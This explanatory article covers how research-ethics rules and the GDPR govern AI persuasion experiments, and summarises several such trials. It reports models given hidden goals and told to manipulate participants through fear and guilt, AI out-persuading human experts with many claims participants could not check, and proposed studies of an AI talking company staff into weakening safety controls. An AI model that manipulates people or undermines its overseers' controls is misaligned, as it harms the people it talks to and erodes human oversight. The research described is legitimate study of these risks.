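# How human-subjects and data-protection rules shape which AI safety experiments get run

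## What rules protect research participants and personal data?

AI safety research studies how AI systems can cause harm and how to prevent it. Researchers can do much of this work without human participants, by testing a model or examining what happens inside it. But they need participants for some questions, such as whether a chatbot can talk someone into a harmful choice, like stopping a prescribed medicine. Researchers have to see how people respond, because they can't tell from the model's words alone whether it persuaded anyone.

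A researcher who wants to run that study faces two sets of rules. Research-ethics rules govern how researchers treat the people they study. In the US, the main ones are in a federal policy called the Common Rule. Committees called institutional review boards (IRBs) apply it by reviewing research on people before it starts. Europeans usually call such a committee a research ethics committee. Data-protection law governs how anyone handles information about people, in research or elsewhere. The best-known example is the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR. Universities, companies and independent researchers fall under these rules to different degrees, and the differences affect which safety experiments get run and who runs them.

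### Where the Common Rule came from

The Common Rule grew out of abuses of research subjects. Physicians in Nazi concentration camps experimented on prisoners, and the trials at Nuremberg after the war produced a code for judging such experiments. In the US, researchers in the Tuskegee syphilis study followed the untreated course of the disease in poor, rural Black men, and kept effective treatment from them long after other patients could get it. In July 1974 Congress passed the National Research Act, which created a national commission to work out the ethical principles behind research on people. The commission set out those principles in the Belmont Report of April 1979. The current regulation still refers to the report, and the full text is on the *Read the Belmont Report* page of HHS, the US health department.

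The commission named three principles. Respect for persons means treating people as able to decide for themselves, and protecting those who are less able to. In practice this requires informed consent, a person's voluntary agreement to take part after learning what the study involves. Beneficence means avoiding harm, and increasing possible benefits and reducing possible harms as far as the study allows, which requires weighing risks against benefits. Justice concerns who carries the burdens of research and who gains from it, so it applies to how participants are chosen.

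For the chatbot study, respect for persons means telling participants enough to decide whether they want a machine to try to change their minds. Beneficence is harder to satisfy, since the study can detect an effect only if some participants move towards a bad choice. The designers would have to stop before participants make that choice, perhaps by measuring their intentions and then correcting any false claims the chatbot made. Justice would count against recruiting people with depression merely because they are easy to sway, but not against including them in a study of how chatbots affect people with depression.

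The commission was thinking mainly of medicine and psychology. In a footnote, it declined to set policy for social experimentation because the problems there might differ substantially, and it left the matter to a successor.

Federal agencies turned the principles into a regulation known as the Common Rule. The Congressional Research Service, in *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026), dates the rule to 1991, when 15 other departments and agencies adopted the health department's text. The agencies revised it heavily in 2017, and the revision took general effect in January 2019. Other agencies have since joined, including AmeriCorps, the federal agency for volunteering and national service, which wrote substantively the same text into its own regulations (AmeriCorps, 2024).

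### What counts as research on a human subject

Two definitions determine whether a study falls under the rule. The current text, *Protection of Human Subjects* in the eCFR (the government's online code of regulations), defines research as a systematic investigation meant to contribute to "generalizable knowledge". Testing and evaluation count if they have that aim. Journalism and authorised operations in support of intelligence or defence do not count.

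A human subject is a living person about whom a researcher obtains information through intervention or interaction, or whose identifiable private information the researcher uses. Intervention includes changing a person's surroundings for the study, and interaction includes communication. So a participant who chats with a model in an experiment is a human subject even if the researcher never learns their name. A researcher who only reads old chat logs with readily identifying details removed has no human subjects and needs no review. A study of public logs that identify people does involve human subjects but qualifies for an exemption.

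The word "about" in the definition of a human subject is hard to apply to people whom researchers pay to label data. Kaushik, Lipton and London (2023), in *Resolving the Human Subjects Status of Machine Learning's Crowdworkers*, point out that these workers often supply information that is not about themselves, which leaves their status unclear. "Identifiable" is also hard to apply. Information is identifiable if the researcher can readily work out who someone is, and the Congressional Research Service notes that some commentators worry AI makes this easier with data that once seemed safe. The rule requires the agencies to re-examine the term at least every four years.

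### Informed consent

Before a study begins, the researcher must normally obtain each participant's informed consent. The standard is what a reasonable person would want to know before deciding, and the key points have to come first. Participants must learn:

- that this is research, what it is for, how long it takes and what they will do;
- the risks and discomforts that the researcher can foresee, and any benefits or alternatives;
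- how far their records stay confidential, and whether data without identifiers may go to later studies;
- whom to contact with questions or after an injury and, if the risk is more than minimal, whether they can get compensation or treatment;
- that they may refuse, or leave halfway, without any penalty.

The consent form may not include a waiver of participants' legal rights. Disclosing the purpose is a problem for the chatbot study, because participants who know that the researcher is testing whether a chatbot can mislead them will be on their guard, and the researcher may then learn little about people who are not. An IRB can relax the consent requirements for some minimal-risk studies, under conditions that matter most when an experiment involves deception.

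### Three levels of review

Full board review is the default. An IRB has at least five members, including at least one with mainly scientific concerns, one with mainly nonscientific concerns, and one with no tie to the institution. A majority of the members present at a meeting must approve the study. They must find, among other things, that its design keeps risks to participants low and that the remaining risks are reasonable given the benefits and the importance of the knowledge.

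Under the eCFR text, an IRB should not count the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained from research among the risks of that research. If the chatbot study found a better way to manipulate people, the danger that somebody would later use it would fall outside the remit of the board, which is there to protect the participants.

Research qualifies for expedited review if it carries no more than minimal risk and falls into a category on a list that HHS publishes. Minimal risk means risk no greater than that of daily life or of routine examinations and tests. The board's chair or one experienced member can approve such a study alone, but only the full board can reject it.

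Exempt research is human-subjects research of low risk that fits a listed category and so escapes full review. Some categories cover surveys, interviews and the reuse of existing data. The one that matters most for experiments with chatbots covers "benign behavioral interventions", and it has several conditions:

- The participant is an adult who agrees in advance to the intervention and to the collection of data.
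- The researcher gathers information only through spoken or written answers or through audio or video recording.
- The intervention is short, painless, harmless and not physically invasive. It is unlikely to do significant lasting damage, and the researcher has no reason to expect that participants will find it offensive or embarrassing.
- The researcher records the answers so that nobody can readily tell who gave them, or a leak would not harm the participant's legal position, finances, job, education or reputation. Failing both, an IRB must carry out a limited check of the privacy arrangements.

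A study that misleads participants about its nature or purpose qualifies only if they agreed beforehand to being misled.

The examples in the regulation are mild: playing an online game, solving puzzles under different levels of noise, and dividing a small sum of cash. A study in which a chatbot argues for one of two charities for ten minutes, and the participant then divides a dollar between them, would easily qualify. A study in which a chatbot urges real patients to stop taking their medicine would not qualify, because it could harm them. Much persuasion research, such as studies on politics or health beliefs, falls between these cases, and the outcome depends on how the reviewer interprets "harmless" and "lasting".

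Live models add some uncertainty because the researcher cannot show the board in advance exactly what the model will write. *IRB Review of AI in Medical Research* (Huang, 2026), a set of slides by a reviewer at Emory University, lists situations that generally call for an extra review by an AI expert, including studies in which participants talk directly to generative AI without a fixed script. A study that uses a fixed model to analyse old scans usually needs no such expert. The slides concern medical studies and are not official Emory policy, but they give an idea of how a board sorts AI studies.

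### Who decides that a study is exempt

A researcher usually cannot declare a study exempt and begin, more because of university policy than the federal rule. According to HHS's *Exempt Research Determination* guidance, the regulations do not specify who decides, and they do not require anyone besides the investigator to be involved. Kaushik and colleagues therefore overstate the rule when they write that an IRB must certify the exemption. The department's Office for Human Research Protections recommends against leaving the decision to the investigator alone, because of the conflict of interest. It would still accept a checklist or web form that lets a researcher start immediately, as long as its determinations are correct.

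Universities tend to be stricter about who decides whether a study is exempt. Ohio State University's *Exempt Research* assigns the decision to a central office. The University of Arizona's *Exempt Research* (2020) assigns it to a designated IRB member and bars investigators from making it. Researchers there have to submit a description and wait, though not as long as for a full review. Much research ordinarily takes this route. In *Suggestions for Improving Exempt Determinations by IRBs*, an administrator at the university in Albany estimates that most studies there are eligible. HHS is considering a revision of the rule that would expand the exemptions.

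### Whom the Common Rule binds

The Common Rule covers research on people that a participating federal agency conducts, supports or otherwise regulates. Unless the research is exempt, an institution that takes federal money for it must give a written assurance that it will comply with the rule. If the institution materially fails to comply, the agency can suspend or end its support for a project.

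Read strictly, the federal rule does not cover a privately funded study at a university that holds federal grants for other work. Ghose's *An Overhaul for Human Research* describes an earlier proposal to cover every study at a federally funded institution, but the text in force does not go that far. Universities often cover these studies through their own policies. Ohio State's policy, for example, applies to all research with human participants. A company or lone researcher that takes no federal research money and has not committed to follow the rule anyway can run the chatbot study without an IRB, unless another law requires one.

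Some researchers whom the rule does not cover still face weaker pressure from publications, conferences and recruitment platforms. WCG, a commercial provider of ethics review, notes that many publications have their own requirements, so an author with no legal duty may still want a review board's letter before starting. The machine learning conference NeurIPS uses its paper checklist to ask authors whether they obtained IRB approval or an equivalent where their country or institution requires it. Platforms that recruit paid participants online set terms for the studies they host.

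It is doubtful how much force publication requirements have, at least in machine learning. Kaushik and colleagues cite a count of 703 papers that used online workers and appeared at the leading language-technology conferences between 2015 and 2020. Only 14, about 2%, mentioned IRB review or an exemption. Some authors may have had approval without reporting it, and many of these workers were probably not human subjects. The count also predates the NeurIPS checklist. Still, the share is very low for a field that was supposed to rely on publication requirements to enforce review.

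### How the GDPR works

The GDPR applies to personal data whether or not they are used for research. Personal data are broadly defined as any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. A user number, a location or an online identifier can be enough to identify someone, and so can a combination of details. A chat log without a name is therefore often still personal data, because the account number can be traced to the user or the user has mentioned an employer, a small town and an illness.

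The GDPR treats pseudonymised and anonymised data differently. Pseudonymised data have lost their direct identifiers, but someone with separately held information, such as a key that matches codes to names, can link them back to a person. They remain personal data for anyone who can reasonably get that information. Anonymised data can't be linked back to a person by any means that someone is reasonably likely to use, and the GDPR does not apply to them. The Common Rule has a lower threshold, based only on whether the researcher can readily tell who a person is, so a dataset can count as non-identifiable in the US and still be personal data under the GDPR.

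Almost anything one does with personal data counts as processing, including storing and reading them. The controller is the person or organisation that decides why and how the data are processed, and it has most of the duties. In the chatbot study, the university would be the controller. The company that supplies the model might be a processor, which handles data on the university's instructions, or a controller itself if it keeps the conversations to improve its products. Independent researchers are controllers too. The GDPR exempts purely personal or household activity, but a study meant for publication would not qualify.

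A controller needs a legal basis for each use of the data. The European Union text lists six:

- the person's consent;
- a contract with the person;
- a legal obligation;
- the protection of someone's vital interests;
- a task in the public interest;
- the controller's legitimate interest, which needs no consent but requires the controller to weigh its interest in the data against the person's rights.

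Public universities often rely on their public-interest task as the legal basis for using personal data, while companies often rely on legitimate interest. Research-participant and data-protection rules are most easily confused over consent. Agreeing to take part in an experiment is different from giving consent as a legal basis for data use, even when a single form collects both. A university can have every participant's agreement to the study and still use its public task as the legal basis for using their data.

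Special categories of data, which include health, political opinions, religious beliefs, ethnic origin, sexual orientation and trade-union membership, get stricter protection. Using them is unlawful unless a listed exception applies, such as explicit consent, and the controller also needs a legal basis. Conversations with chatbots often contain such data. A participant whom a model is trying to persuade about medicine or an election will probably reveal some within minutes, even if the researcher doesn't ask for it.

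People whose data is used have rights against the controller, which must tell them who it is, why it wants the data and who will receive it. They can ask for a copy, have mistakes corrected and, in many circumstances, demand deletion or object to the use. The controller normally has a month to respond. Some of the general rules are looser for research. For example, the EDPB (2026), the board that brings together Europe's data-protection authorities, accepts in draft guidelines that researchers may store personal data for longer than the original purpose required. Ravia and Hammer (2026) report in *EDPB Adopts Guidelines on Processing Personal Data for Scientific Research* that the guidelines address commercial research as well as academic and public-sector work.

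The GDPR also applies outside Europe. It binds any organisation with an establishment in the EU whose activities involve the data, as well as organisations with no European office if they offer goods or services to people in the EU, whatever their citizenship, or monitor their behaviour there. A Californian company that offers its chatbot to people in Germany has to follow the GDPR for their conversations, even if all its servers and employees are in the US. National authorities can fine an offender up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The EU is negotiating amendments, but *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* (White, October 2026) reports that the member states want to keep the current definition of personal data.

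### Why a study can satisfy one and breach the other

The Common Rule protects people from what is done to them in a study, while the GDPR governs data about people, regardless of who holds it or why. Suppose a federally funded American team runs the charity version of the chatbot study with a partner university in Dublin. The participants are adults who agree in advance, and the American university confirms that the study is exempt because a leak of the answers would hurt nobody. The researchers then send the conversations, with user numbers attached, to an outside company. The study can comply with the Common Rule and still breach the GDPR, because nobody told the participants who would receive their data.

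The Common Rule can apply to a study that the GDPR barely covers, and vice versa. For example, a federally funded researcher might put a tablet in a railway station and let passers-by chat with a model that tries to change their minds about vaccination, without telling them it is an experiment. If the tablet stored no text, only a running count of how many people changed their answer, the study would involve almost no personal data covered by the GDPR. But the researcher would have experimented on people without their consent and without review, which the Common Rule exists to prevent. By contrast, a company that searches its own users' conversations for signs of manipulation must satisfy the GDPR for its European users, but the Common Rule will usually not apply to it.

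## What can a persuasion experiment with consent test?

Researchers who get consent from every participant can still measure how far a conversation with an AI moves people's opinions, whether people then sign a petition or give up money, and whether the AI is more persuasive than a human. Review boards have let researchers hide from participants that a chatbot is trying to change their minds. But researchers can't set out to do anyone real harm, and they learn only about people who volunteer.

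Two large trials from 2026 studied AI persuasion with consenting participants. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) tested whether Google's Gemini 3 Pro could manipulate people in conversations about public policy, finance and health. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared several leading models with human persuaders, including champion debaters and professional fundraisers.

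### From recruitment to debriefing

A typical trial recruits paid volunteers through a platform such as Prolific. Reviewers want researchers to choose participants fairly and to keep people who are easily harmed away from unnecessary risk, so the trials usually take only adults. Some trials restrict recruitment further. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) studied whether chatbots can steer shoppers towards sponsored e-books, and they invited only people who had already told Prolific that they would join studies involving deception. This strengthens the consent, but these participants may be more alert to tricks than ordinary shoppers, or may mind them less.

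A consent form that states the full purpose of a study can put participants on their guard. It can also create a demand effect, in which some participants guess what the study is looking for and supply it to be helpful. So researchers often keep the purpose vague or use a cover story. Akbulut and colleagues told participants in the finance and health studies that they were trying out a new AI platform. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues instructed models to argue for real petitions without revealing that they were trying to persuade. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026), participants learned only afterwards whether they had talked to a person or a model.

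Salvi and colleagues came close to testing how much a franker consent form would change the results. Their 2,012 participants chose an e-book using either a search page or a chatbot, and the researchers had randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. On a search page that listed sponsored books first, 22.4% of participants picked one. With a chatbot that actively pushed those books, 61.2% did. When the researchers warned participants about the chatbot's promotion and labelled the sponsored books, 55.5% still picked one.

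That difference is not statistically significant, but this doesn't show that warnings have no effect. The researchers chose a sample size to detect gaps of about 10 points, and the warned group took part about three weeks after the other, so they could easily have missed a modest effect. The warning was also milder than a full explanation of the study. Participants could keep their book or take a dollar instead, and they chose again after the researchers had fully explained the study. Even among those who had read the warning, the share who kept the book fell by about 5 points, so the full explanation seems to have told them something new.

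Older evidence also suggests that being open with participants may distort results less than researchers fear. *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) describes a 2019 test by Mummolo and Peterson, with over 12,000 participants, in which telling people the hypothesis did not alter the measured effects. But that test used survey experiments, and a chatbot that argues back for ten minutes gives a suspicious participant much more to react to.

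After consenting, participants state their opinion, often on a scale from 0 to 100, and they state it again after the conversation. Asking twice lets researchers measure how much each person's opinion changed. However, participants who are asked for the same opinion before and after discussing it with a chatbot can guess what the study is about. Reviewers rarely object to the survey questions themselves, but they will want to know how the researchers store answers about politics or health.

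Reviewers expect the risk to stay low during the conversation and participants to be free to leave. Keeping the risk low restricts the topics and tactics. Letting people leave can distort the result, since those annoyed by the chatbot may quit before the second measurement, leaving a more persuadable group. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), 178 people dropped out, some because of connection errors. Hackenburg and colleagues lost between 3.5% and 5% of participants in each of their four experiments comparing AI with human persuaders. In two of them, dropout differed between the groups, so they checked how much it could have changed the result and found that the AI was still more persuasive.

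The control group raises few ethical problems, but it determines what the measured effect means. Hackenburg and colleagues had their control group chat with an AI about a neutral topic, so their figures show the whole effect of a persuasive conversation. Akbulut and colleagues gave theirs information cards that also favoured one side, so their figures show only how much larger the conversation's effect was than that of one-sided reading. This makes the two sets of results hard to compare directly.

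The debriefing comes last. Akbulut and colleagues used a video and a written explanation, followed by a compulsory quiz to check that participants had understood. A good debriefing deliberately undoes at least some of the persuasion, so researchers who survey the same people a month later are measuring how well the effect survived a correction that people outside the experiment don't get.

Debriefing is harder with a chatbot than with fixed materials, such as a single misleading article. Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026), in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, point out that researchers developed much of the guidance for fixed materials, whereas a chatbot gives every participant different arguments, including some the researchers did not anticipate. Wardle and colleagues also read the transcripts of an earlier trial in which a chatbot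 tried to talk people out of conspiracy theories, and found that some participants became angry. "I can't argue with a computer," one wrote. Such people might leave believing the theory more firmly than before. Wardle and colleagues suggest following up with participants, or excluding those who seem likely to react this way. Exclusion would protect them, but it would also remove from the data some of the people the chatbot affects worst.

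### The harmful manipulation study

Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies, one for each combination of three topics and three countries, with 10,101 participants (3,749 in the US, 3,590 in the UK and 2,762 in India). They randomly assigned participants to three groups. One group read the cards. The second talked to a version of Gemini that had a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy, and instructions to use manipulative tactics like stirring up fear or guilt. The third talked to a version with the same kind of hidden goal but instructions not to invent misinformation or deceive. Each conversation lasted at least five exchanges.

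The researchers measured whether participants who started on the opposite side from the model switched sides, and whether those who already leaned its way strengthened their view, defined as moving at least halfway from their starting point to the end of the scale. Participants then had two chances to act on their beliefs. In the policy study, they could sign a petition and donate part of a $3 bonus to a campaign group. In the finance study, they could ask to see an adviser and stake an extra dollar on their chosen investment. In the health study, they could ask to see a health adviser and give up some of their bonus for a trial of a food supplement.

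The table gives odds ratios for the version instructed to manipulate. A ratio of 1 means the conversation did no better than the cards, and a higher ratio means it did better. An asterisk marks a result whose 95% confidence interval includes 1.

| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthened their view | 1.46 | 4.76 | 1.04* |
| Switched sides | 2.10 | 3.44 | 1.42 |
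| Signed, or asked for advice | 1.34 | 1.20* | 1.07* |
| Gave up or staked money | 1.25* | 1.52 | 1.16* |

In the finance study, 65% of the participants who started on the other side switched after talking to this version, compared with 35% of those who read the cards. In the health study, the figures were 55% and 46%. The effects on money were smaller. In the finance study, 62% of participants staked their extra dollar after the conversation, compared with 52% after reading the cards.

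The version without instructions to manipulate did almost as well on policy and finance. In the policy conversations, 8.8% of its replies contained a manipulative tactic, compared with 30.3% for the other version, yet the two did not differ significantly on any policy outcome. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less persuasion. Much of what the trial measured may therefore be ordinary persuasion, and the paper acknowledges this by calling its measure "persuasive efficacy". On health, however, the version without those instructions strengthened people's views less often than the cards did. The paper suggests that Gemini's safety training on health may have made it duller to talk to, and participants did rate it as more repetitive. The health cards were also unusually persuasive.

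Results from one country did not reliably predict results in the others. Participants in India differed significantly from those in the US or the UK in 22 of 24 comparisons. This matters for consented trials in general because, as Wardle and colleagues note, researchers have run almost all of them in English and in richer countries.

The study had approval from an internal Google DeepMind ethics committee chaired by independent academics. The EU's AI Act prohibits certain manipulative practices only if they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. Akbulut and colleagues measured milder outcomes. They say their main reason was ethical, since it would not be defensible to "induce real harm" in an experiment on people. They also wanted to detect many kinds of manipulation, and small individual harms can add up across a society. As a result, a trial with consent can't directly measure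 the kind of harm the law is concerned with, and regulators have to judge how the milder outcomes relate to it.

To avoid harm, the researchers also had to use fictional campaign groups, investment funds and supplements, and no one received the donations. They barred participants from leaving the browser window so that they couldn't look up the campaign groups. At home, someone talking to a persuasive chatbot can open another tab and check. By removing one of the most common defences against manipulation, the trial may have overstated the effect.

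### AI against expert persuaders

Hackenburg and colleagues ran four preregistered experiments, meaning they published their plans before collecting data. They recorded 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged typed messages with an AI or a human for a median of 14 minutes, and rated the proposal again.

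The AI systems moved opinion about 13 or 14 points further than the neutral chat did. Ordinary Prolific users managed 4.7 points, professional canvassers 6.9, the winners of a persuasion tournament 7.2, and elite debaters 8.3, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation. After the researchers coached the debaters with a tool that showed them what the AI would have written in their place, the debaters reached 9.7 points, still about 4 short of the AI.

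Speed and volume explain much of the AI's lead. When the researchers limited it to human message length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Without those limits it made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, compared with 12 when slowed down, and the number of claims predicted persuasion whether or not they were true. Participants could barely tell when a partner was giving them false information. This makes the debriefing problem worse, because researchers would have to check and correct thousands of claims they had not written.

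The fourth experiment used real money. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. On average, people who talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more than the control group, and people who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more.

An ethics committee at the University of Oxford and the Research Assurance Board of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, approved the research. All participants gave informed consent, but the researchers did not tell them whether their partner was a human or an AI. They also did not ask participants to guess, because most took part several times and the question could have affected later conversations. The researchers published 24 example transcripts and withheld the rest, because the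 conversations often contain personal data and someone could use them to train more persuasive models. Wardle and colleagues would probably support withholding them, since they warn that even transcripts without names can reveal who someone is.

These experiments had real consequences, while Akbulut and colleagues had to invent theirs, probably because of the causes participants were asked to support. A donation to Save the Children hurts nobody. The petition study went further, since participants gave their real names and email addresses to campaigns on subjects such as asylum and facial recognition, and learned about the experiment only afterwards, but the campaigns were lawful and mainstream. Researchers have to fake the outcome when it is harmful, so a consented trial can't reproduce the case that matters most for safety, where a chatbot talks someone into something both real and harmful.

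### What these trials leave out

None of these trials tests whether a chatbot can incite someone to violence or recruit them to an extremist group. None focuses on people in a mental health crisis, on children, or on the effects of talking to the same persuasive chatbot for months. The evidence supports attributing only some of these gaps to ethics review.

Ethics limits the use of the most harmful content. Akbulut and colleagues report that replacing participants with simulated ones ruled out real harm and also let them instruct Gemini to "act more adversarially than was acceptable in human studies". According to *Recalibrating the Compass* (2025), concern for participants' well-being often limits experiments on hate speech, disinformation and online harassment. A trial of incitement or extremist recruitment would face a stronger version of this objection, because if it worked, some participants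 would leave more willing to hurt people.

Milder versions may be possible. Hackenburg and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI persuaded people to adopt conspiracy beliefs. *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (Levy, Yang and Pelrine, 2026) suggests that a structured debriefing that corrects the false claims can reduce the ethical problem. So it seems researchers may persuade participants of something false, as long as they make a serious effort to correct the belief afterwards.

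Other gaps have more practical causes. Levy and colleagues want to know whether an AI could talk employees of an AI company into weakening its safety controls. They have proposed experiments with people but have so far tested the design only on models. The first obstacles they name are that such employees are in high demand and that the trust employees have in an AI they work with every day is hard to recreate. They mention ethics only when discussing long studies or studies in real workplaces, which they say would pose "logistical and potential ethical hurdles". They don't report that any board has turned them down.

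Time and money are the main obstacles to testing long exposure. The rules don't restrict a trial to one session, and another team has run a covert persuasion study for eight weeks. Hackenburg and colleagues themselves recommend testing repeated conversations. The concentration on English-speaking participants is also unrelated to protecting people.

Children and people in crisis are harder to classify. Akbulut and colleagues list mental health, companionship and romance as subjects that others might study, but don't say why they left these out. The rules probably contribute indirectly. The US exemption for harmless interventions covers only adults, and the recruitment platforms supply adults, so a researcher who wants quick approval and a large sample will leave teenagers out before any board sees the proposal. The rules make a study of teenagers slower and more expensive than the alternatives,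 even though nobody has forbidden it.

No one can say how often this happens. The ethics statements in these papers record approvals but no refusals. When a board rejects a design, or a researcher drops one because rejection seems likely, there is usually no paper. Published papers can show that ethics affected some designs, as it did for Akbulut and colleagues, but not how many studies never started.

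### Do people behave differently because they know they are in a study?

A vague consent form hides the purpose of a trial, but participants still know that they are in one. That knowledge could affect the results in several ways, not all in the same direction.

Participants are more attentive than they would be elsewhere because they are paid to sit through a conversation that many people would abandon after the first message. In the petition study, Hackenburg and colleagues call this "captive attention". Trials are therefore better evidence of how a conversation can affect someone who has it than of how many people a chatbot would persuade in ordinary life. Participants may also be less wary because they assume that a research study is safe, or more wary because they suspect a trick. Or they may report the opinion they think the researchers want.

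Measuring donations of real money is a good way to address the last of these worries, because people can say they now agree with a policy without giving anything up, but a donation comes out of their bonus. In the Save the Children experiment, the control group could donate from the same £1, so a general wish to look generous can't explain why people who had talked to the AI gave more. Those who talked to the AI could still have guessed that the researchers hoped for a donation, but so could those who talked to a canvasser, and the AI raised 14.7 pence more than the canvassers did. A demand effect could explain that gap only if people felt more pressure to please an AI, or a stranger whose messages read like an AI's, than to please a professional fundraiser.

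Hackenburg and colleagues' second answer is that an effect lasting for months is hard to attribute to participants telling researchers what they want to hear. In September 2026 they contacted their participants again, and 2,782 people from the first three experiments re-rated the policies, five to ten months after the conversation. The AI's effect in this group had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, but it was still detectable. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. The argument is convincing for the 1.9 points that remained, but it does little to show whether the other 11 were real persuasion that wore off or just politeness.

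An AI's effect on what people do can differ from its effect on what they think, so behaviour isn't simply a more honest measure of opinion. In the petition study, which had 14,779 participants, talking to an AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other. But the models and instructions that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation was close to zero in the first experiment and weak in the second, although with only 15 and 8 combinations to compare, the researchers could have missed a moderate link. Facts seemed to change opinions without producing extra signatures, and most of the extra signatures came from people who already supported the cause. A trial that measures only opinions may therefore miss a chatbot's ability to get sympathisers to act, which could be more dangerous than its ability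 to change opinions in a case like extremist recruitment.

The stakes are also very small. Giving up part of a £1 bonus that arrived minutes ago is easy, and the results of Akbulut and colleagues suggest that persuasion weakens when people have to give something up to act on it. In their policy study, the odds of switching sides doubled, but the increase in donations was too small to distinguish from chance. Some participants may have only been polite about their beliefs, or they may have changed their minds but not enough to give up three dollars. In either case, these outcomes are weak evidence of whether a chatbot could get a patient to stop taking a medicine. Larger stakes would provide better evidence, but they would also make the study harder to approve, and participants would still know they were in a study. A team at the University of Zurich avoided that last problem by testing persuasive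 AI on Reddit users without asking for their consent.

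## When may researchers hide that an AI is involved?

Most persuasion studies hide something from participants, but the Zurich team hid the experiment itself. How research-ethics rules and professional codes treat concealment depends largely on whether researchers leave a fact out, say something false, or study people who don't know that a study exists.

### Omissions, lies and unknowing participants

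Participants who haven't heard every detail still know they are in a study and can leave it. Hackenburg and colleagues, for example, didn't tell people whether their partner was a human or an AI. In *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), 24 volunteers wearing virtual-reality headsets argued with a chatbot that could adapt to their heart rate and pupil size. They learned about the sensing only before the third of four conversations, and the researchers debriefed them at the end. The omission came close to a lie if the experimenter's wording suggested that the sensing was only starting at that point.

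Some research questions require researchers to lie about whether an AI is involved. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which people discussed matters such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. The researchers told some participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to a person, but a language model wrote all the replies. Participants who thought their partner was an AI argued back less and were persuaded more. Saying nothing about the partner would not have worked, because the researchers wanted to measure the effect of the belief itself, so both groups needed the same kind of partner but different beliefs about it.

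People who don't know about a study can't refuse it, leave it or weigh its risks. Social scientists have still run such studies for years, for instance by using automated accounts to rebuke people for racist abuse on Twitter and counting how often those people did it again. Researchers usually justify this by arguing that people don't behave naturally after signing a consent form.

### What the Common Rule allows

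The Common Rule allows deceptive studies by two routes. The quicker one is the exemption for harmless interventions, which requires participants to agree beforehand to being misled. Without revealing the deception, the consent form can say that some of what participants hear may be false and that the researchers will explain the full purpose only at the end. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), the chatbot's instructions said that the user had signed a waiver accepting possible deception and would learn the correct answers afterwards. The exemption requires an agreement like that, and the study must also be brief and harmless. It can't cover deceptive studies of people who don't know they are participating, because they can't agree beforehand.

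The other route goes through an IRB, which can waive consent or alter the consent process. If it waives consent, researchers don't have to ask people whether they want to take part. If it alters the process, researchers still have to ask but may leave out some of the usual information, such as the study's purpose. They must still tell people what a reasonable person would want to know before deciding. That requirement is hard to reconcile with deception, because a reasonable person may well want to know what the researchers are hiding.

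For either step, the eCFR text requires the board to find and document that:

- the research involves no more than minimal risk;
- the researchers could not practicably carry it out without the waiver or alteration;
- if they use identifiable private information, they could not practicably do the work with information in a non-identifiable form;
- the waiver or alteration will not adversely affect participants' rights and welfare;
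- participants will get further relevant information afterwards, whenever that is appropriate.

A board weighs the value of the knowledge when it decides whether to approve a study, but that value isn't one of the criteria for waiving consent. If a study poses more than minimal risk, the board can't waive consent, however important the research is.

Most of the argument is about the second condition, because researchers often say that being honest with participants would ruin the experiment. There is some evidence against this. In *Just the Facts* (2026), researchers tested an AI that talks people out of conspiracy theories, and told one group outright that the AI would try to persuade them. Belief in that group still fell by 9.1 points. This was about 1.8 points less than the estimate for the standard version, a difference that was not statistically distinguishable from zero. In *Slapping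 an "AI-generated" label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing them*, Hedrih (2026) reports on an experiment with more than 1,500 Americans in which labelling a policy message as the work of an AI or of a human expert did not change how persuasive it was.

The studies that Tomaino describes found that people were easier to persuade in a conversation when they thought they were talking to an AI. So a researcher who hides the AI may get a smaller effect than one who discloses it. A general claim that disclosure spoils results therefore seems hard to accept as a reason for concealment. A review board would need to know which result disclosure would spoil, and why.

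The last two conditions depend partly on whether a debriefing can undo the deception. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Models argued for or against a conspiracy theory the participant was unsure about. They raised belief as well as lowering it, and later corrections reversed the increase. This is encouraging for studies that briefly mislead participants, as long as researchers can reach them again and get them to read the correction.

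### What psychologists and economists expect

Professional codes add their own requirements. The American Psychological Association's *Ethical Principles of Psychologists and Code of Conduct* (2017) allows deception only if the study's expected scientific, educational or applied value justifies it and no effective honest alternative is feasible. If psychologists can reasonably expect a study to cause physical pain or severe emotional distress, they may not deceive people about it. They must explain any deception as early as is feasible, preferably when the participant finishes the study and at the latest when data collection ends, and must let participants withdraw their data.

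Unlike the Common Rule's waiver conditions, this standard counts a study's importance as a reason to allow deception. It is stricter about what happens afterwards, since the federal rule sets no deadline for debriefing and gives participants no right to withdraw their data. A separate standard lets psychologists go without consent in a few situations, such as anonymous questionnaires and observation in natural settings, or where the law or institutional rules permit it. The association is revising the code, and its 2026 convention programme, *Ethics Committee Presents*, lists a session on the current draft and the public comments submitted by March 2025.

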